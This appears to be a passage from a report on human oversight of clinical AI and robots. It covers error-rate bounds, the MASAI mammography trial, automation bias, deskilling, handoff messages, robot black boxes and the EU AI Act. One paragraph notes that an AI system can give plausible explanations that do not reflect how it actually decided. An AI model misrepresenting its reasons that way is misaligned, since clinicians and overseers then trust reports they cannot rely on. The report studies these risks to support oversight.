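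About three months after the launch of Doctronic's AI, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fortune (2026), however, had reported in January that the AI was already prescribing with "no doctor required". The office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed and rated their risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

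This update omits the numbers of renewals and disagreements, so readers cannot calculate an override rate from it. Even that rate would not show how many of the AI's mistakes the clinicians had missed.

### What 100 cases without an error can prove

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a machine that errs once in 50 cases has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 without a mistake. Let *r* be the true error rate, *n* the number of cases and *c* again the share of errors that reviewers catch. The chance that they report no errors is

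(1 − *r* × *c*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small error rates, it is approximately

*r* = 3 / (*n* × *c*)

If the physicians catch every error and find none in 100 cases, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 3%. If they catch only 40% of errors, roughly the share of wrong incision lines that surgeons rejected in the experiment on gallbladder images, the bound rises to about 7.5%. Among 10,000 later patients, that would mean up to 750 wrong prescriptions instead of 300.

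| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3% | 12% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

A reviewer who catches no errors would always report a clean record, so the cases would set no bound. After 90 good prescriptions in a row, a physician may also grow complacent and check the next ten less carefully, so *c* can fall just as the record begins to look convincing.

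Seeded errors would help here too, though a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. If physicians caught 8 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate of *c* would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. If *c* were 19%, 100 cases in which physicians caught no errors would only put the upper bound on the error rate at about 16%.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that the software stays the same. Early patients may be younger and healthier than later ones. If the company replaces the underlying model, the earlier cases don't directly measure the new model's error rate, so restarting the count would be safer.

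The bound also covers all errors alike, from a slightly unsuitable cream to a dangerous drug. If a serious mistake occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% in the first 100 prescriptions and 39% in the first 500. Nolla's restriction to a short list of skin treatments probably protects patients from serious harm more than the early reviews do. Doctronic's reviews have to prevent more harm because its drugs offer less of that protection.

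Once physicians check only a sample, many errors can occur before they find one. If they review a random 10% of prescriptions and catch 40% of the errors in that sample, they find one error in 25 on average. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time would write about 2,500 prescriptions for each error found. Physicians should therefore keep sampling at random but also review a larger share of risky cases, such as patients who take several drugs.

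A regulator also needs to decide in advance what happens if reviewers find an error. With perfect reviewers, one error in 100 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the bound is about 12%. After such a result, it would make little sense for the company to move to the next stage just because it has reached its hundredth patient.

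A pilot needs about 300 cases with no errors found to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, assuming reviewers catch every error. If they catch 40% of errors, it needs about 750. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 40% would reduce the 750 to about 470, provided the two miss errors independently. That assumption is optimistic if both read the same summary from the machine, because neither would see a fact that the summary omits.

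## AI in cancer screening: sorting mammograms, and lost skill in colonoscopy

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. Two readers find about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one does, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which mammograms need the second radiologist. It randomised almost 106,000 women and followed them for two years, and it is the strongest evidence so far that a machine and clinicians can divide decisions safely.

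### How MASAI divided the work

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure and the interim results. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned the woman's images to one of two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read them without AI. In the AI group, the reading went as follows:

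1. Software called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's verdict.
3. Each radiologist knew the score but first looked at the images without further help. For scores of 8 to 10, the software then showed marks on suspicious areas.
4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
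5. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and could take a doubtful case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

At least one radiologist therefore read every woman's mammogram, and the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Its deferral rule determined only whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram too.

| Interim results | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
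| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 617 | 614 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The AI group needed 36,886 fewer readings, a reduction of 44.3%. That is almost exactly the number of women with scores of 1 to 9 (36,815), so nearly all of the saving came from not having a second reader for their mammograms. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at an assumed 50 examinations an hour, it would be about 740 hours.

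At this stage, the difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the full trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a significant increase of 29%.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. In the interim results, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers and the other group had 38. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. If the single readers had been missing dangerous tumours, many would have shown up as interval cancers.

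Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI procedure met that limit, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

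### How far the radiologists followed the score

The interim results also show where the cancers were.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, not flagged | 2,385 | 2 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, flagged as riskiest | 490 | 2 | 136 | 4 |

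Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 flagged women, although their instructions made recall the default. This is good evidence that they did not automatically accept the software's flags. They also seem to have been right to dismiss most of the other 301 flags. The whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers, so even if all of them were among these 301 women, nearly three-quarters of the women had no cancer diagnosed before the next screening.

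It is less clear how well the radiologists corrected the software when it gave a cancer a low score. They found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, but that number doesn't show how many they missed. People tend to do badly at tasks like finding one cancer in 5,000 images, and a low score may make it harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten British screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but a missing mark seems to have reassured the readers, much as a missing prediction did in Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

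### Twenty-seven radiologists with wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with a supposed AI system suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

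| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still got more than half of these cases wrong. Like the first Pakistani trial, the experiment did not test how participants performed without advice.

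A later experiment avoided this problem by having nine readers judge the same brain scans with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports that when the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This supports Dratsch and colleagues' finding for beginners and suggests that experience may protect readers better than the earlier figures imply. But each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, and the two studies used different tasks.

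### Why both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the advice is wrong, while MASAI measured results for all women, including the great majority whom the software sorted well. The Swedish radiologists could have been just as easy to mislead without much effect on the totals. In the Dratsch experiment, the inexperienced group's accuracy was 79.7% with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. At those rates, overall accuracy is about 62% if 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, and about 79% if 1% are wrong.

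Real screening software rarely misses cancers, largely because few women have one. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of 447,676 examinations, puts missed cancers at 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the cut-off score for raising an alarm. False alarms are far more common, at about 11% even with the highest cut-off score. Radiologists therefore get regular practice at rejecting false alarms but hardly any at finding cancers the software missed.

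The advice also took a different form. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the radiologist had to choose a category and the system suggested one, so she could copy it. A MASAI score indicated how likely cancer was, and the radiologist still had to decide whether to recall the woman. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence that decision. A faint shadow is almost certainly harmless in a group with one detected cancer per 5,000 women, but it warrants more tests in a group where more than a quarter have cancer. A radiologist who changes her threshold to match the score is using it correctly, as long as the score is reliable.

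Screening also allows time for checks. Two radiologists can take time to discuss a mammogram, and a woman they recall has further tests before anyone treats her. The researchers could then check the results against biopsies and a cancer registry, and count interval cancers over two years. Without that follow-up, they would have known that radiologists were looking at fewer images, but not whether more cancers were being missed.

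Programmes outside Sweden have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and that recalls were slightly lower with AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell. Neither study was a randomised trial, so differences other than the use of AI may explain part of the gain.

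MASAI took place at one reading centre with one AI product, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience, so its success may not carry over to a new hospital or a new version of the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the data differed from those in their earlier tests and the threshold needed recalibrating. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI once they know that studies have found it safe.

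### Colonoscopy without the AI

MASAI did not test whether its radiologists became worse at reading mammograms without AI. A Polish study looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and AI marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it.

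In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who had started using AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real and AI caused it, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found but now missed.

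The study was observational, so the drop in detection may have causes other than lost skill. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69), but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. A seasonal change or a general decline at the centres would also look like an effect of AI in a simple before-and-after comparison. The doctors may also have kept their skill but taken less care when the AI was off. That would be no better for patients, but reminders or slower inspection might fix it, whereas restoring lost skill would require practice.

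A plausible explanation for any loss of skill is that doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's box to appear may search less of the screen when they work without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far while they used AI.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

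Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

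AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might occur during use and then fade. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, which gave them little reason to depend on it. The trial did not count polyps under 5 mm. In Repici and colleagues' trial, much of the benefit of AI came from small adenomas, so a loss of skill might also be greatest for these. Even for larger polyps, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. For the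 beginners, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of data from Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after clinics introduced AI, though learning over time could again have masked a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better in their own colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

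The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. A loss during regular use remains plausible, and this is the kind that matters for handoffs, because a robot hands a decision to the surgeon while she is still relying on it.

### Keeping the surgeon able to take over

If a surgeon loses skill, she is less likely to succeed when the robot hands over to her, and a deferral rule based on her earlier performance will still call her when she can no longer help. Surgical robots may cause a larger loss of skill than colonoscopy software does. The software helped the Polish doctors only with looking for growths, and they still steered the camera and removed the growths themselves. A surgeon with 200 operations a year who left 95% of them to a robot would do only ten herself, and those would be the hardest if the robot handed over only what it could not manage.

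*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that hospitals regularly check how clinicians perform without AI. This is sensible but difficult with ordinary patients, because a hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before AI and 34 after, far too few to show whether any one of them had declined. Recorded or simulated cases would work better because every case could contain a growth of known difficulty. A simulator could also test surgeons' movements.

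Hospitals could also have surgeons perform some operations entirely by hand to stay in practice. If the robot has better results than the surgeon, though, those patients face a higher risk for the benefit of later patients, and the hospital should tell them so. Practice on a simulator avoids this problem if it preserves the skills the surgeon needs in a real emergency.

In *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) call for training in "readiness to resume direct control". They consider the evidence on robotic colonoscopy much less mature than the evidence on AI detection. Most of the evidence on robotic colonoscopy comes from engineering work, laboratory tests and small early studies in patients. No robot has been tested in a trial like MASAI, which could calibrate and test its sorting rule on tens of thousands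 of similar examinations.

The biggest difference is that the second radiologist can read a mammogram hours later without putting the patient at risk, while a surgeon may have to take over from the robot within seconds. MASAI is also of little use to designers for morally salient decisions, since its score estimates the risk of cancer and doesn't account for what the woman wants.

Its method could still work for the parts of robotic surgery before the first cut. Software could score the risk of each robot's plan the day before the operation, one surgeon could review every plan, and a second could also review the riskiest tenth. The hospital would then have to follow the patients, including those whose plans were scored as low-risk, to find out whether the sorting was safe.

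## What should be written down at a handoff

A hospital can learn whether its robots' handoffs are safe only if somebody records them. A nurse who takes over a decision needs a few relevant facts within minutes or seconds, while an investigator, perhaps weeks later, needs to know everything that mattered and in what order it happened. A message detailed enough for the investigator would slow the nurse down, so the robot should send her a short message and keep a fuller log.

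### What doctors tell each other at a shift change

Hospitals already have a model for the short message in I-PASS, a format doctors use to hand over patients when their shift ends. The letters stand for five items, and the right-hand column shows how a care robot might adapt them.

| Item | At a shift change | In a robot's call about a refused dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How long the decision can safely wait |
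| Patient summary | Why she is in hospital, what has happened and the current plan | Which drug, why she takes it and what happened this morning |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | What the nurse has to decide |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | What the robot will do if nobody answers |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The nurse says in her own words what she has understood |

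*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS with doctors in training on children's wards at nine hospitals. The study covered 10,740 admissions and compared the six months before I-PASS was introduced with the same calendar months afterwards. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries from preventable errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

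The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. But injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), which makes a general change in the patients or in the counting less likely. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. Medication errors, which matter most for a medicine robot, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100. The hospitals also ran workshops, observed handoffs and put up posters, and the study can't separate the effects of these activities from those of the format.

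Later results are mostly favourable. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* reports that adverse events fell by almost half in a study of 32 hospitals of different kinds, though Boston Children's helped to develop I-PASS. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handoffs remained more complete after 18 months, but readmissions did not fall significantly. The main weakness seems to be that people stop following the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. A robot has an advantage here because it will fill in the form every time.

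The last item is the hardest to carry over to a robot's handoff. Repeating the main points back reveals what a clinician has misunderstood, which pressing "OK" on a screen does not do. A robot that can hold a conversation could ask the clinician what she is about to decide and correct her if she names the wrong drug.

### What the robot's message should contain

A shift change is also a scheduled conversation between two clinicians, while a robot's call interrupts someone. One Finnish region's medicine dispensers make 25 or so calls a day, which would take a manageable hour or so at 2.5 minutes each. A surgeon with three seconds can read about a dozen words, so the robot's message to her can include little more than the problem and what the robot is doing about it.

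Some designers of AI agents have begun to specify such messages. Yarlagadda, Bandara and colleagues (2026), in *Train the Trainers*, describe a prototype for soldiers in psychological distress. A fellow soldier gives first-line support, and if he decides to involve a clinician, an AI agent drafts a summary of the assessment, the behaviour he observed, the actions taken so far and the practical constraints. That is a sensible core. A robot that makes the call by itself should add why it is calling, what it doesn't know, and any suggestion of its own, labelled as such. For a fictional patient, Mrs K., the message might read:

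- **Task:** give bisoprolol 5 mg, a heart medicine, at 08:00.
- **Done so far:** offered it twice. The tablet is now locked away.
- **Why I am calling:** second refusal of a drug on the doctor's call list.
- **Evidence:** she said "No, not that one" and "It makes me dizzy."
- **Not known:** her pulse and blood pressure, and when the dizziness began.
- **Time limit:** please decide by 10:00. If nobody answers by 08:30, I will call the duty manager.
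- **Robot's suggestion:** offer the tablet again at 09:00.

Including the last line is debatable. I-PASS has an action list, so doctors routinely tell each other what to do next, and a good suggestion saves time. But the trials of wrong advice suggest that a bad suggestion would sway the nurse too. A refused dose can usually wait, so in this case the robot should withhold its suggestion until she has entered her own view.

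A message can influence a nurse even when it leaves out the robot's suggestion. "Third refusal this week" and "took 40 of her last 43 doses" can describe the same patient, and a nurse will probably worry more about the first. Designers should choose one format and use it for every patient, so that the software doesn't select whichever fact supports its suggestion.

The stated reason also has to be the real one. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that explanations can make people trust a system too much if they don't reflect how it reached its decision. For example, a language model can write a plausible reason for a call that a simple timer triggered. The message should name the rule that triggered the call and label any generated explanation as generated.

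### A flight recorder for robots

For the fuller log, Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, an Oxford computer scientist, proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an "ethical black box" because, they argue, it would be unethical not to have one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a draft standard for it. The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it can't affect what the robot does. By default it stores motor positions and sensor readings about every two seconds, a camera image about every ten, and each command the robot is given. Once the memory is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest.

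The draft has a field for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, such as "obstacle detected", but this field is optional, like nearly all the operational data except the time. A recorder could therefore comply without storing why the robot called a nurse. The draft has no standard field for the reasons behind the nurse's decision, although a manufacturer could add one.

A hospital would need to change some other details for handoffs:

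- A family may complain weeks after a missed dose, when the robot has overwritten the entries. The robot should copy the minutes around every call to permanent storage.
- Two-second readings suit a slow care robot. At that rate, the investigators of the Tempe crash would have had only two or three entries between the first detection and the impact.
- Each entry carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, so anyone who alters an entry can calculate a new checksum to match. Qi and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering, which matters if the manufacturer holds the data.
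- The robot, the nurse's phone and the patient's record each have a clock, and they may disagree. The draft stores both the robot's time and the recorder's. Even so, its sample log contains a command stamped 11 seconds earlier than the entry before it, presumably a typing error.

The developers have built working recorders for two small robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). They later built one for an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the wearer's arms. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) used it in a staged warehouse accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out a scuffle in which the wearer's colleague fell. The wearer then went back to work alone, and a box fell on him. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, interviewed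 everyone and read the log.

They worked out the second accident with confidence, because every value in the log had dropped to zero when the exoskeleton lost power. They couldn't establish whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of it. The result is a modest success, since the developers were testing their own recorder and a total loss of power is about the easiest failure to spot. The fault is more instructive, because it shows why a log should record when a sensor is not working. Otherwise, a reader may take missing data as evidence that nothing happened.

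*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case that is closer to a medical handoff. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot had lost its connection to the sensors in her flat and had asked aloud for help several times. Rose probably didn't understand the request. The investigators recommend that the robot should alert a maintenance engineer instead, over a backup connection. If the log had recorded only whether the robot asked for help, the call would have looked successful, so the log also has to show whom the robot called and whether that person responded.

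Some operating theatres have recorders too. The OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto, combines video of the room and of the inside of the patient with sound and vital signs, so that reviewers can look for errors and distractions that nobody reported. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute because they miss every event that nobody chose to report. This limits the survey that Winfield and colleagues cite, which covered 10,624 reports about robotic surgery to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths.

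Finding errors doesn't by itself prevent them, and it is hard to measure whether recording makes surgery safer. A team may take more care just because a camera is running, and that effect may fade. Recordings also can't help prevent errors if nobody watches them, as seems to have happened with Uber's videos of its operator.

### What standards and the law require

IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems published by the engineering association IEEE (2022), explicitly covers care robots. It sets separate levels of transparency for users, certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal disputes, and the public. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates the need for the standard with driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why.

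*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft levels for accident investigators. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the robot's makers must provide |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes the robot's main decisions |
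| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Under the draft of IEEE 7001, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a hospital learns very little from a claim of compliance. The hospital should ask for level 4 for investigators, because a level 3 log would show that the robot called the nurse but not why. Even a level 5 log would record the nurse's click as a user command, without her reasons.

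Article 12 of the European AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, which include medical devices.

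The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must name the people who verified the result. The Act does not explicitly require this of a surgical robot's log, although it requires human oversight of both kinds of system.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, software versions and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It points out that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight, none of which system logs record. This reading of the law is open to dispute, because Article 12 refers to the functioning of the system and never mentions a person's reasons. The paper's argument still seems right as advice to a hospital, since the Finnish dispensers' log had the same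 gap.

### A complete record

Here is an invented example of a full record, for Mrs K. Her doctor has listed the drugs for which a second refusal triggers a call. The robot's rule here is simpler than the weighing of duties in the Andersons' design.

| Time | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:00 | Robot offers bisoprolol 5 mg. Patient: "No, not that one." | Robot |
| 08:01 | Robot asks why. Patient: "It makes me dizzy." | Robot |
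| 08:10 | Robot offers it again and she refuses. Rule 4 fires (second refusal, drug on call list). Robot locks the tablet away and calls the nurse | Robot |
| 08:14 | Nurse opens the message, with the robot's suggestion hidden. Two other calls are waiting | Call system |
| 08:15 | Nurse starts a video call. Patient says she has felt dizzy on standing since Monday | Call system, nurse |
| 08:19 | Patient uses her own monitor: pulse 46, blood pressure 98/60 | Nurse |
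| 08:20 | Decision: withhold the dose and phone the doctor now | Nurse |
| 08:21 | Reason: "Slow pulse and low pressure, probably from the drug. She knows that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and would accept a lower dose." | Nurse |
| 08:22 | Robot's suggestion appears: offer again at 09:00. Nurse rejects it | Call system |
| 08:40 | Doctor changes the dose to 2.5 mg from tomorrow | Doctor |
| A week later | Pulse 58, no dizziness, no further refusals | Nurse |

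The takeover time was about five minutes, from the call at 08:10 to the start of the video call. The record also covers the morally important part of the decision, since it shows that somebody asked why Mrs K. was refusing, told her about the risk and found out what she would accept.

A typical system log of the same morning might contain four accurate entries: dose offered, dose refused, nurse notified, nurse approved withholding. The log would be identical if the nurse had pressed the button without reading anything, because a recorded click is not proof that she considered the decision.

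The fuller record is better evidence of judgement because the nurse's reason rests on facts that were not in the robot's message. She could only have learned about Monday and the pulse of 46 by asking, and the call system has its own record of the video call. The fuller record still isn't proof of judgement, because she could have made up the readings, or talked to Mrs K. for five minutes and then decided badly.

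Making the reason compulsory would not solve this, because people would soon paste in stock phrases with as little thought as Bainbridge's operators might give to their readings. Letting a language model draft the reason from the log would be worse, since the text would look thoughtful even if the nurse had given the decision no thought. Software should fill in the times and readings, but the nurse should write or dictate the reason herself.

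A hospital can test a record by hiding the decision and the reason, giving the rest to a second nurse and asking what she would do. If she can't decide, the record is missing something. The four-entry log, for example, would give her nothing to base a decision on. If she decides differently, the two nurses can discuss why. This test won't catch a nurse who invents readings or approves everything, so the hospital would still need seeded errors and the other checks for rubber-stamping.

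A record of handoffs leaves out the cases where the robot should have called a clinician but didn't. Suppose Mrs K. had mentioned her dizziness on Tuesday and then swallowed the tablet. Rule 4 would not have fired, and she would have kept taking a drug that was slowing her heart too much. The robot should also log what patients say about their medicines when it decides not to call, and someone should read a sample of those entries.

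### Privacy, blame and workload

The most serious objection to keeping these records is that it puts a recording device in a sick person's home. The draft black box can store sound clips and camera images, and a patient may also want to keep a refusal private. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with privacy in their paper on IEEE 7001. The hospital cleaning robot in their example avoids it by logging no personal data, but a robot that hands out medicine can't do that.

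To limit what it stores, the robot can overwrite its raw data after a day, saving only the minutes around a call. It can also store a transcript instead of the audio, once the nurse has confirmed the wording with the patient. Qi and colleagues recommend removing personal details from logs where possible. The remaining records could still harm patients, so patients should know what the robot keeps and who can see it. Some may reasonably prefer a simple dispenser that records less.

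Clinicians may also write to protect themselves. A nurse who expects a lawyer to read her reason may leave out her doubts, which are often the most useful part. Aviation deals with this by restricting the use of information that investigators collect after a major accident. It may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, as Winfield and colleagues explain in their paper on robot accidents. Hospitals could treat the robot's black box the same way.

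That works less well for the nurse's own entries. They belong in the patient's medical record, and a patient who comes to harm has a strong claim to know who decided what, and why. A record that includes the conditions she worked under would protect the nurse better. If she had made a mistake, then without the entry showing two other calls waiting at 08:14, she could easily have become the moral crumple zone for a manager who gave her too many patients.

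Keeping a handoff record also takes time. I-PASS added almost none, but it improved a conversation that doctors were already having, whereas a robot's handoff record is new work. In the example, the robot and the call system produce most of the morning's entries automatically. If the nurse takes 30 seconds to enter a decision and the reason for it, 25 calls a day would add about 13 minutes of work across the region. Trivial calls, such as when the patient was only in the bath, need just a single tap.

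A surgeon can't write while stopping a bleed. The recorder can capture the robot's call, the moment she took control and what she said aloud, and she can dictate her reason after the operation. The record should show that she added her reason later, when she already knew the patient's outcome.

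## The European AI Act and its demand for effective oversight

A good record shows afterwards whether a clinician was really in control. Article 14 of the European AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, doesn't define "effectively".

### What the overseer must be able to do

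Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The manufacturer can build them into the machine, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The manufacturer of a surgical robot, for example, might build in a stop button and instruct hospitals to keep a surgeon at the console.

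Article 14 then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to a surgeon.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | A surgeon supervising a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Knows that nobody has tested the robot on scarred tissue, and notices when it pulls too hard |
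| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Remembers that she may accept a wrong incision line because software drew it |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Knows how often this robot is wrong when it shows 90% confidence |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Draws her own line or operates by hand |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Presses stop, and the robot holds the tissue without tearing it |

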